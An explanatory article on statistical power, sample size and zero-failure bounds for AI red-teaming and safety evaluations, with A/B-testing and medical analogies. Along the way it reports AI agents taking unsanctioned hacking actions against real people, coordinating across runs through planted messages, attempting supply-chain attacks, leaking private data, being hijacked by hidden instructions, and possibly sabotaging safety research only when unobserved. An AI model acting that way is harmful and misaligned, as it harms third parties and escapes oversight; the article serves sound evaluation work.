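# Sample size and minimum detectable effect in AI red-teaming and safety evaluation

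## What a safety evaluation counts and what a null result can mean

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system does something unsafe, such as giving a user instructions for a weapon, leaking private data or sabotaging its users' work. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and some governments have institutes that run their own. In red-teaming, the adversarial kind of safety evaluation, testers play the attacker and try to make the system misbehave. Testers make a limited number of attempts, but the people who read the results care about the far larger number of uses after release. The value of a good result therefore depends heavily on the sample size, which is the number of attempts.

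The name "red team" comes from American war games, in which a red team played the enemy against a blue team. Computer security borrowed it for exercises in which skilled attackers try to break into a network. Testers of an AI model may start from instructions on what it is not supposed to do, then try one prompting strategy after another to get the unwanted behaviour, according to a 2025 description by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A 2023 US executive order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues called that definition strikingly vague because it doesn't specify which flaws to look for or who should look for them. They compared six real exercises and found that some teams were hand-picked experts, some were crowdworkers or visitors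 to a live event, and some were other language models.

CSET's workshop report also notes that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. One reproducible failure is enough to prove a weakness. A search that finds no failures provides some evidence that there are none, and statistical methods can be used to calculate how strong that evidence is.

### Trials, failures and graders

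A trial is one run of the test procedure, scored as a failure or not. A failure is the unsafe outcome the evaluation looks for, as defined by its scoring rule, and the grader is the person, program or model that applies the rule. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, uses "trial" in almost the same way, to mean each attempt at a task. It recommends several trials per task because a model's output varies from run to run. The same prompt can produce a refusal once and a full answer the next time.

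The smallest kind of trial is a single prompt from a fixed set. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model, describes one such test. Attacker models wrote jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) on biological, violent and cybersecurity topics. A prompt counts as a failure if the tested model gives unsafe help, and OpenAI reports the share of attacks the model refused.

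A run takes longer when the model is an agent, meaning that it works through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) put four models to work as research assistants in a simulated AI company and gave them openings to sabotage safety research. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.) One of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also played the user and made up the tools' responses. Each trial was one simulated work session, and a failure was an act of sabotage. A grader model flagged a small share of the sessions. The researchers read a subset of the flagged sessions, judged all of those to be false alarms, and reported no instances of sabotage. They had no confirmed case to tune the grader on, so they relied on their own reading of the transcripts.

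The model playing the user could rewind a conversation and retry from an earlier point, so one session could contain several branches, and the team had to decide how to count them. For outcomes such as a model remarking that it might be in a test, the team kept separate figures for the last branch, any branch and the average over branches.

In an expert campaign, each attempt may depend on earlier ones. Feffer and colleagues compare six red-teaming exercises, including OpenAI's work on GPT-4. In that exercise, specialists worked in an open-ended way, with fewer limits on time and computing than crowd teams had, and the results of early rounds set the priorities for later ones. When an expert sends a hundred prompts, each shaped by the last answer, the prompts are not a hundred separate trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, counts the whole campaign as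 one trial.

The unit has to be explicit because the same events give different numbers under different units. In July 2026 UK AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times on seven models, with open internet access. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread over 10 of the runs. If the run is the trial, that is 10 failures in 122, or about 8%. Dividing 19 by 122 would not give a failure rate, because one run can contain several such actions. OpenAI's card gives an estimated success rate of 8.5% for attackers who tried to hijack Astra through instructions hidden in outside content. That is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a scenario, so the chance per attempt is lower.

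The failure rate, written p, is the probability that one trial, drawn in a stated way, ends in a failure. Kaur points out that p depends on the test procedure, the scoring rule, the threat that the testers have in mind and the way they sample, as well as on the model. For example, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and found roughly half as many serious flags for misaligned behaviour as with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Later the same month, UK AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both findings can be correct because they are rates for different trials.

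### Fifty clean trials

The simplest model of a series of trials makes two assumptions. Every trial has the same probability p of failure, and the trials are independent: for a system with a given p, knowing how one trial ended gives no help in guessing how another will end. Under these assumptions the number of failures in n trials follows the binomial distribution,

P(k failures) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

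where the fraction in front counts the ways to place k failures among n trials. For k = 0 the formula shrinks to (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of no failure multiplied by itself n times. Anthropic's guide does the same sum for success: an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials gets through three in a row with probability 0.75³, or about 42%.

Suppose a system fails, on average, once in 100 trials. The chance that a tester sees no failures in 50 trials is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

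| True failure rate | Chance of 50 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% |

Fifty trials without a failure are strong evidence against a failure rate of 10% but weak evidence against 1%. They barely help distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000, because a system with either rate would nearly always pass. A larger test has the same problem with rarer failures. Kaur calculates that a system that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 59% chance of showing no failures on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests.

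In the hacking exercise at UK AISI, Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, accounted for 43 of the 122 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. The other five models had 44 runs between them, fewer than nine each on average, and the investigators attributed no unsanctioned action to any of the five. This is weak evidence that they behave well, because a model that misbehaves in 10% of runs has a 39% chance of showing no misbehavior in nine independent runs. The runs in the exercise were also not all independent. One agent left public messages telling others how to reuse the accounts and files it had created, and later agents found the messages and followed them. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs with misbehavior, but because of this contact between runs, they are not nine separate pieces of evidence about how often it misbehaves.

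### Two questions behind "we found nothing"

A "null result" can mean either that testers observed no failures in one system's trials or that they compared two systems and found no statistically significant difference. Testers who report no failures are usually asking whether the system's failure rate is below some level, while those comparing two systems are asking whether one fails less often than the other.

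The sabotage study produced a null result with no observed failures. Kirk, Souly and colleagues obtained another in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, where four newer Claude models committed no unprompted sabotage. Such a result supports an upper limit on p. The limit falls as clean trials accumulate but never reaches zero. Souly and colleagues claim only "initial evidence" for one of their models. They also worry that a model might sabotage research only where it is confident that nobody will catch it, a possibility the upper limit doesn't cover.

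A comparison between two systems may not show whether either is safe. If two systems each fail in 20% of trials, an accurate comparison will find no difference between them, and neither is safe. In one test of Astra, OpenAI took very hard hacking problems and placed an easier, forbidden target in the surrounding test infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of cases at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. That difference is large enough to need little statistical analysis, but the result is much weaker evidence about Astra alone. OpenAI warns that a zero observed attack rate does not show that the model would respect every such boundary in real use.

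The two questions also require different sample sizes. By Kaur's figures, if the failure rate of concern is 1%, a system that fails at that rate has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a failure. Detecting that a new model has cut the rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts for each of the two models, and a test of that size will still miss the improvement one time in five.

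### Significance, power and confidence

Suppose a tester runs 100 trials on each of two systems. System A fails once and system B fails five times. B's observed failure rate is five times A's, but counts this small vary a lot by chance. A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven if both systems had the same failure rate. For these counts, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small numbers, gives about 21%. The significance level, conventionally 5%, is the rate of false alarms the tester will accept when there is no real difference. Since 21% is above 5%, the difference is not significant.

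A non-significant result does not mean there is no difference. Suppose the true rates are 1% for A and 5% for B. If the tester repeated the experiment many times, the difference would be significant in only about 19% of the repetitions. This figure is the test's power, the probability that it detects an effect of a stated size when the effect is real. With 19% power, "not significant" is the expected outcome whether or not B is five times worse, so it provides little reassurance. Experimenters usually aim for 80% power. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a comparison of a given size detects with the chosen power. The same calculation can start from a difference and give the sample size needed to detect it. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a function that takes a difference between two models and returns the number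 of test items needed to detect it at 80% power.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that, over repeated experiments, produces a range containing the true rate at least 95% of the time, or close to it. In the example, the exact intervals run from below 0.1% to 5.4% for system A and from 1.6% to 11.3% for system B. The two systems could be equally bad, or one could be many times worse than the other, so reporting these ranges is a more honest way to describe the 200 trials than reporting "no significant difference". Having "95% confidence that the rate is below 1%" does not mean there is a 95% probability that the system is that safe. That probability would also depend on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand, which the interval does not take into account.

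OpenAI tested Astra on disallowed requests that combine text and images. It found that Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and wrote that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". Astra may be no worse than Sol on hate, or it may be worse by too little for the test to detect. With the minimum detectable effect, a reader could judge how large a decline the test might have missed.

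Large effects can be detected with few tasks. Anthropic's guide recommends starting with 20 to 50 because early changes to an agent tend to have big, visible effects. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%, and a few dozen prompts for each model would usually have been enough to show which was better. The difference between the models on replayed coding tasks is harder to detect because serious flags are rare. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the security company Socket, reports 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, against 73 for Sol. If OpenAI had replayed only 500 tasks with each model, neither model would have had any flags about 37% of the time, assuming that flags are independent and that each task has at most one.

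Few safety tests can run to 54,000 trials. According to UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the record of a single agent run typically fills the equivalent of dozens of pages, all of which a person or an automated system has to grade. Expert campaigns also take up the time of people who are hard to find. There is still little written guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US standards agency, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge", and NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI testing institutes, excludes red-team testing from the scope of its best-practice document.

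Companies that experiment on their websites have long had a routine for choosing a sample size. Before they start, they choose the smallest effect worth detecting, fix the significance level and the power, and compute how many visitors they need. The routine suits them because visitors are easy to get and purchases or clicks are fairly common. In a safety evaluation, one trial can take days of an expert's time and the most likely number of failures is zero, so parts of the routine may not work.

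## How online experiments set sample size, and what rare failures do to the formula

In an A/B test, a web company shows each visitor one of two versions of a page, chosen at random, and compares how often the two groups click or buy. In *Practical Guide to Controlled Experiments on the Web*, Kohavi, Henne and Sommerfield (2007) explained the method to companies new to it. They covered power and sample size because introductions to the subject often left both out.

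### The two-group formula

Each of the two groups has n users, and each user scores 1 for a purchase and 0 for no purchase. If a share p of users buy, a single score has variance σ² = p(1 − p), where variance is the usual measure of how much a quantity varies by chance. Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. Subtracting one group's average from the other's adds the two variances, which gives 2σ²/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of the error that chance introduces into the measured difference:

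SE = σ√(2/n).

If a company repeated an experiment with large groups many times, the measured differences would form a normal (bell-shaped) curve around the true difference. When the two versions are equally good, 95% of measured differences fall within 1.96 standard errors of zero. At the 5% significance level, experimenters therefore call a difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors above or below zero.

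Now suppose the true difference is δ. The curve keeps its width, but its centre moves from zero to δ. In any normal curve, 80% of the area lies above a point 0.84 standard errors below the centre. For 80% power, that point has to coincide with the significance threshold, so

δ = 1.96 SE + 0.84 SE = 2.8 SE.

Putting σ√(2/n) in place of SE and solving for n gives the sample size for each group:

n = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ² = 15.68σ²/δ² ≈ 16σ²/δ².

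*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) derives the formula in the same way and rounds the constant up to 16 to be safe. Here δ is the minimum detectable effect (MDE). Solving for δ gives the MDE of a test whose size is already fixed, δ ≈ 4σ/√n. Halving the MDE takes four times as many users.

Suppose 5% of a shop's visitors buy something, and the shop wants to detect a relative change of 5%, from 5% to 5.25%. Then σ² is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and δ is 0.0025, so the shop needs 16 × 0.0475/0.0025² = 121,600 users per group, or 243,200 in total. The 2007 guide uses a more cautious formula, designed for 90% power, and gets a total of just under 500,000 for the same case, twice as many. By that formula, detecting a 5% change in revenue would take 1.6 million users in total, because the amount visitors spend varies much more, relative to its average, than whether they buy.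 Detecting a 20% change in purchases would take only about 30,000.

### What makes large samples practical online

A busy online shop can find 121,600 visitors per group because they come anyway, and showing half of them a different page costs almost nothing. Microsoft alone now runs 100,000 A/B tests a year, according to *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026). Random assignment is also easy. A program picks which version each visitor sees, so the groups of visitors differ only by chance. Clicks and purchases are fairly common too, but not always. *Sample size*, a guide from the security company Avast, notes that sales per page view are usually below 1% and that such low rates require large samples.

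The formula also requires independent observations, a condition experimenters can break by accident. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, describe a company that assigns users to versions at random but counts visits as its observations. The standard formula gives a sample size of 1,440 visits per group. But visits by the same person tend to end the same way, so each extra visit adds less information than a new person would. After allowing for this, the company needs 949 users per group, who make nearly 4,000 visits between them. The team extended one of its own experiments from a planned one week to four.

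The remaining choice is the smallest effect worth detecting. Kohavi, Linowski and their co-authors base it on records of similar tests, average gains at large companies and, with more caution, polls of practitioners. At Airbnb, the average successful change to search improved the conversion rate (the share of visitors who buy) by 0.3%. By that standard, a 5% improvement on a 5% conversion rate is large.

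### Three replications of a claim about rounded buttons

In 2023, Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported in the *Journal of Consumer Research* that changing square elements of a web page to rounded ones had raised the click rate by 55%, from 7.19% to 11.18%, in a test with 919 visits. The p-value was 0.037, meaning that if the shape made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 3.7% of the time. Kohavi and colleagues did not believe the result because they had reviewed thousands of A/B tests and rarely seen a gain over 2% or 3%.

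Before starting their own tests on two Norwegian websites, Obs and Obs-BYGG, the researchers publicly set an MDE of 2%. At the original study's click rate, this takes about 516,000 users per group. When neither site showed a significant difference, they lowered the MDE to 0.5% before starting a third test at SeaWorld Orlando, a theme park.

| Test | Users per group | Change in click rate | p-value | Power to detect a 2% gain |
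|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 445 and 474 visits | +55% | 0.037 | 3% |
| Obs | 977,000 | +0.73% | 0.09 | 99.7% |
| Obs-BYGG | 1,125,000 | +0.29% | 0.60 | 94.9% |
| SeaWorld Orlando | 1,448,000 | +0.16% | 0.20 | 100% |

None of the three replications found a significant difference. The pooled data, from more than 7 million users, showed a gain of 0.21%, which was also not significant. The tests were large enough to detect the effects the team had chosen in advance, so these null results are informative. The 95% interval around each estimate ends below 2%, so a gain of 2% on those sites is very unlikely. A gain of 0.21% is still quite possible, since even the SeaWorld test had only 39% power to detect one that small. The replications were not exact copies, because the original website no longer exists and the tests changed different buttons, but those differences would have to matter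 a great deal to reduce a 55% gain to less than 1%.

The original figure was probably a case of the "winner's curse". In a very small test, only a very large measured difference can reach significance, so any significant result is likely to be an exaggeration. If the true gain were 2%, a significant result in the right direction from a test of the original size would overstate it by a factor of about 28 on average. Similarly, a developer who tries several safety fixes on a few dozen prompts each, and reports the one with a significant effect, will probably overstate how well it works.

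### Applying the formula to rare failures

Safety evaluators can use the same formula with an unsafe act in place of a purchase. Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model has half the failure rate of the old one, so that p falls to p/2 and δ is p/2. The two models have different variances, so σ² becomes the average of the two. When p is small, 1 − p is almost 1, the variances are close to p and p/2, and their average is 0.75p. The number of trials for each system is then

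n ≈ 15.7 × 0.75p/(p/2)² ≈ 47/p.

| Failure rate, old and new | Trials per system | Expected failures, old and new |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | about 4,670 | 47 and 23.5 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | about 47,000 | 47 and 23.5 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | about 470,000 | 47 and 23.5 |

The required number of trials grows as one over the failure rate because the comparison depends on the number of failures, and clean trials add little. A count of rare, independent events typically varies by about its own square root. The gap between 47 and 23.5 failures is 2.8 times √(47 + 23.5), which matches the 2.8 standard errors in the derivation. Whatever the failure rate, the developer needs about 70 failures across the two systems, and collecting them takes ten times as many trials if failures are ten times rarer. In the formula, σ² shrinks in proportion to p and δ² in proportion to p², so σ²/δ² grows as 1/p.

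With single prompts and an automated grader, 4,670 trials per system is affordable. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the developer needs 94,000 trials in total. Very few organisations could pay for that many if each trial is an agent run with a transcript of dozens of pages.

A comparison needs somewhat fewer trials if the new model cuts the failure rate by much more than half. But even if the new model never fails, the old model must fail at least six times for the difference to be significant under Fisher's exact test. For an 80% chance of six or more failures, the old model needs about 790 trials if it fails 1% of the time and 7,900 if it fails 0.1% of the time, and the new model needs the same number. A developer who has completely fixed a rare problem may therefore be unable to prove it by comparing the two models.

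Large increases in the failure rate take fewer trials to detect. If a new model raises the rate from 0.1% to 1%, roughly 1,100 trials per system are enough. With only 100 agent runs per system and an old failure rate of 1%, the new model's rate must be a little over 10% for the test to have 80% power. Small comparisons can therefore detect a very large increase, but they will usually miss a doubling of the failure rate.

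### Power analysis reaches language models

Language model researchers were slow to take up these methods. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found that their field had largely ignored statistical power. They compared the estimated MDE of several widely used test sets with the improvements papers claimed. On MRPC, which has 1,725 items, the MDE was 1.62 percentage points and the average claimed gain was 0.63. On QQP, which has 390,965 items, the MDE was 0.11 points and the average claimed gain was 0.36. They estimated that only 46% of the published comparisons they examined had adequate power.

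Card and colleagues used a paired test, which was possible because two models can answer the same questions. A/B testers usually cannot use one because each visitor sees only one version. McNemar's test, the standard method for such paired data, counts only the items on which exactly one model succeeds, because the rest don't help show which model is better.

Pairing can also reduce the number of prompts needed to compare rare failures. Suppose again that the failure rate halves from 1% to 0.5%, and that the old model also fails on every prompt where the new one fails. The models then differ on 0.5% of prompts, always in the new model's favour, and about 1,600 shared prompts are enough instead of 4,670. This is the best case, and pairing saves almost no prompts if the two models' failures are unrelated. In either case, the number of prompts needed is still inversely proportional to the failure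 rate.

Card and colleagues recommend simulation for designs too complicated for a formula. The researcher assumes a true difference, generates thousands of artificial data sets that contain it, runs the planned test on each, and takes the share of significant results as the power. Simulation also works when failures are so few that the normal curve is a poor approximation.

Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, adapted the sample-size formula to present-day models, which may give a different answer each time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. Chance then enters in two places: which questions the test happens to contain, and which answers the models happen to give. If both models answer every question K times, the number of questions for 80% power is

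n = 2.8² × (ω² + s²/K)/δ².

Here ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' average scores, and s² is the variance from randomness in their answers, summed over both models. Pairing helps because ω² is smaller when the models do badly on the same questions. With ω² = 1/9 and no randomness in the answers, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions.

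Collecting several answers per question helps when a test has few questions. In Miller's example, with 198 questions, ω² = 1/9 and s² = 1/3, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the MDE from 13.2% to 7.5%. More answers would help little, because even an unlimited number would leave an MDE of about 6.6%, all of it due to the choice of questions.

How much repeating prompts helps measure rare failures depends on whether the failures are confined to certain prompts or can occur on any of them. Asking again adds nothing if a model always fails on the same 1% of prompts, but if it has a 1% chance of failing on every prompt, ten answers to each of 467 prompts are as informative as one answer to each of 4,670. Testers can check which case is closer to the truth by repeating a sample of prompts. Miller advises against reducing the variance by lowering the temperature, the setting that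 controls how random a model's answers are, because this also changes the model's behaviour. In a safety test, it could hide a failure that appears in only a few answers out of a hundred.

### The power of eight safety test sets

Kaur calculated the power of eight widely used test sets to detect a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. None reached 80%. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for a version of SafetyBench with 2,100 questions. HarmBench, with 400 prompts, had 18.7%, and AdvBench, with 520, had 22.6%. These figures and Kaur's requirement of about 3,700 prompts per model are based on one-sided tests, which test only for an improvement. That is why the requirement is lower than the 4,670 in the table above.

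Kaur's power figures depend on assumed failure rates. Kaur applied the same rates to all eight sets, so the figures differ only because the sets differ in size. The sets also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and show whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur acknowledges all of this, and says that published failure rates for leading models are sparse and that different assumptions would change the percentages. At an assumed rate of 8%, half of the sets have enough power.

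A second weakness is that Kaur's simulation treats the two models' results as separate samples, although in practice both models would answer the same prompts. A paired analysis could need far fewer prompts, but the shortfall is large. Without pairing, a set the size of AdvBench has 80% power to detect a halving of the failure rate only if the old model fails on about 7% of prompts or more. The audit is best read as a calculation of what any few hundred prompts can do. Its power figures apply only to comparisons between models. Kaur separately checked how well the sets can bound a single model's failure rate, and found that at a rate of 1% several are large enough for that but too small to compare two models.

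Low power also makes positive results less trustworthy. Kohavi and colleagues calculated in 2022 that if one change in ten works and tests have 20% power, 53% of statistically significant improvements are false positives. At 80% power, 22% are. Nobody knows what share of safety fixes work, so these numbers don't carry over directly, but a test that finds a significant improvement on a few hundred prompts is worth repeating on new prompts before anyone relies on the result.

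### Showing that a system is no worse

Developers often want to claim that a new model is no less safe than the old one. A non-significant difference, like the one OpenAI reported for Astra on hate, is not enough to support that claim.

Medical researchers face the same question when they want to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as the standard one, and they use a non-inferiority test. Before the study, they set a margin for how much worse the cheaper drug's results can be. Afterwards, they calculate a confidence interval for the difference and claim "no worse" only if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

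Suppose the old model fails in 1% of trials and the developer will accept a rise of at most 0.5 percentage points. The new model passes if the interval for the change runs from −0.3 to +0.4 points, but not if it runs from −0.2 to +0.9. An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference in either case. Here the burden of proof is on the developer, who can't show that the rise is within the limit by running too few trials, because a small test gives a wide interval. An equivalence test applies a margin on both sides, so it can show that two systems differ by less than a stated amount.

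The same formula gives the sample size, with the margin in place of δ. If both models truly have a 1% failure rate, the developer needs about 6,200 trials per system for 80% power with that margin. An equivalence test needs about 8,300, because the interval has to lie between the two margins. If the failure rate and the margin are both ten times smaller, both numbers are about ten times larger. Choosing the margin may be the hardest part, because the developer has to say openly how much extra harm would be acceptable.

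In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 AI agents access to a simulated user's calendar, messages and other apps, and checked whether the agents passed on private information to the wrong people. Each agent faced the same 117 scenarios. On average, the agents leaked something in 67.9% of them, ranging from 13.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At the average rate, the unpaired formula gives an MDE of about 17 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a difference as large as the one between those two agents. Using the same scenarios for every agent can lower the MDE. Goel and Gurevych also ran smaller follow-up experiments on two or three agents and reported the results as "non-significant contrasts rather than equivalences", so they did not treat the lack of a significant difference as evidence of no difference.

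### A laboratory study with very few successes

A study can also lose power because the outcome is rarer than the planners expected. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI improves beginners' ability to do laboratory work that could be misused, a gain known as uplift. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group had internet access with AI tools blocked. The other had internet access and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

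The participants worked alone, without instruction, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks, so each participant counts as a single trial, and each trial is very expensive.

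Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and the ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If 6.6% of beginners succeed without AI, the upper end of the interval corresponds to about 17% succeeding with it.

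In its power analysis, the team expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. About 75 people per group give 90% power to detect a gap that wide. Specialists and experienced forecasters in a companion survey predicted 12% and 27%, which was also too high. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the study had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of finishing (the chance of finishing divided by the chance of not finishing) and 73% power to detect a tripling.

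Power calculated after a study can mislead if it is based on the observed effect, because the result then only restates the p-value, as Kohavi and colleagues showed in 2022. Hong and colleagues avoided this by using the observed baseline with fixed effect sizes, so readers can see what the study could have missed.

They designed the study to show that AI helps, and it did not show that. Showing that AI doesn't help would have required a margin and many more people. Ruling out a rise of 6.6 percentage points, enough to double the internet group's rate, would take about 220 people per group if AI truly made no difference, nearly three times as many as took part.

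The team had more statistical power for more common outcomes. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of significance. When the team split the tasks into smaller steps, the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22. After seeing how few people had finished, the team added an analysis that pooled all five tasks, and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These results suggest that mid-2025 models gave a modest benefit. Measuring partial progress adds power, but it is a less direct measure of danger than a finished product.

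*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a computer-based study, found a much clearer effect. Access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. By the two-group formula, about 100 independent trials per group are enough to detect a change of that size. The starting rate was about as low as in the laboratory study, but the large effect keeps the required sample small. Answering a question also takes far less time than eight weeks of laboratory work.

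## How many clean trials bound a failure rate

Showing that a new model fails half as often as an old one takes about 70 failures across the two, and collecting them takes many trials when failures are rare. Testers can use fewer trials to bound a single system's failure rate, by asking how high it could still be after n trials without a failure.

### The zero-failure bound

A system with failure rate p gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which this probability is exactly 5%:

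(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

At any higher rate, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. Taking logarithms gives a simpler version. The equation becomes n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996, and when p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. After 10 clean trials, the rule gives 30% and the exact bound is 26%, but after 520, the number of prompts in AdvBench, they are 0.577% and 0.574%. Both calculations assume independent trials, and the true bound is higher if the trials tend to end the same way.

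Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularized the rule among doctors with their 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* One of their examples, reused in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002), is about a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients to make scans clearer. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The new agent has caused none in its first 167. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the standard agent. The new agent could therefore be much safer than the standard one or much more dangerous. It would take 1,996 patients without a reaction to bound the new agent's risk at the standard agent's level.

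*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators also tell companies in their guidance to use the rule to assign a frequency to some side effects that nobody saw in the trials and patients reported only after the drug went on sale. This can make a side effect look more common than it is, because a small trial gives a high bound however rare the side effect is.

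The bound is a worst case, so it is a poor estimate of the actual rate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5n) instead. In one of their examples, 1% of sepsis cases nationally end in a preventable death, and a hospital that has changed its procedures sees no such deaths among 50 patients. Their formula gives 0.8%, and they conclude that the change reduced the risk. That conclusion is too strong, because the hospital would have had a 61% chance of seeing no preventable deaths even if the risk had stayed at 1%. After a clean run, the formula's answer depends only on n, so a tester could get a lower estimate for any system by planning a longer test.

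### Clean trials needed for a target rate

To plan a test, the tester fixes p in advance and solves for n:

n = ln α / ln(1 − p), rounded up,

where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Here p is the target failure rate, the rate that the test must be able to catch. Choosing it is a separate problem, but its effect on the sample size is simple.

| Target failure rate | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
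|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Each row requires about ten times as many trials as the one above. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more trials, so a stricter confidence level adds far fewer trials than a stricter target.

The target failure rate corresponds to the MDE in an A/B test, and the chance that a system failing at that rate produces at least one failure corresponds to power. With a 1% target and 299 trials, that chance is 95%. A missed effect corresponds to false certification, in which a system whose failure rate is at or above the target passes because it produces no failures. With the same target and number of trials, the risk of false certification is 5% for a system that fails 1% of the time and 0.2% for one that fails 2% of the time.

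Any claim about a clean test needs to include the failure rate the test was meant to detect. StrongREJECT, one of the eight test sets in Kaur's audit, has 313 prompts. That is enough to test for a failure rate of 1%, but a system that fails 0.1% of the time has a 73% chance of passing.

Confidence and failure rate are both percentages, and even specialists can mix them up. In *Binomial Distribution*, a guide for statisticians at the US Army Research Laboratory, Collins (2010) imagines a client who wants 90% confidence that a system is 95% reliable. The client would need 45 runs with no failures or 77 with one. The guide instead gives 29 runs with no failures or 46 with one, which are the numbers for 95% confidence that the system is 90% reliable.

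A test can also be too small for any result to pass. Collins gives the example of a 3% target failure rate and 99% confidence. Even 100 trials with no failures aren't enough, because a system with a 3% failure rate would produce that result 4.8% of the time. Getting that probability below 1% takes at least 152 trials.

### Acceptable systems that fail the test

An A/B tester limits both false alarms and missed effects, but the planning formula above limits only false certification. An acceptable system can still happen to produce a failure and not pass.

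In a reliability demonstration test, a manufacturer tests a number of items, such as parachutes, and the product passes if few enough fail. *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (Wilson and Farrow, 2019) describes the consumer's risk, that a bad product passes, and the producer's risk, that a good product fails. In the usual significance test, the null hypothesis is that the product is only as reliable as the target, so the conventional 5% significance level limits the consumer's risk, whereas in an A/B test it limits false alarms.

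Industrial inspectors plot the chance of passing against the true defect rate in what they call an operating characteristic curve. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* recommends these curves for deciding how much testing is worth its cost. For a test of 299 trials with no failures allowed, the curve contains these points:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97% |
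| 0.05% | 86% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |

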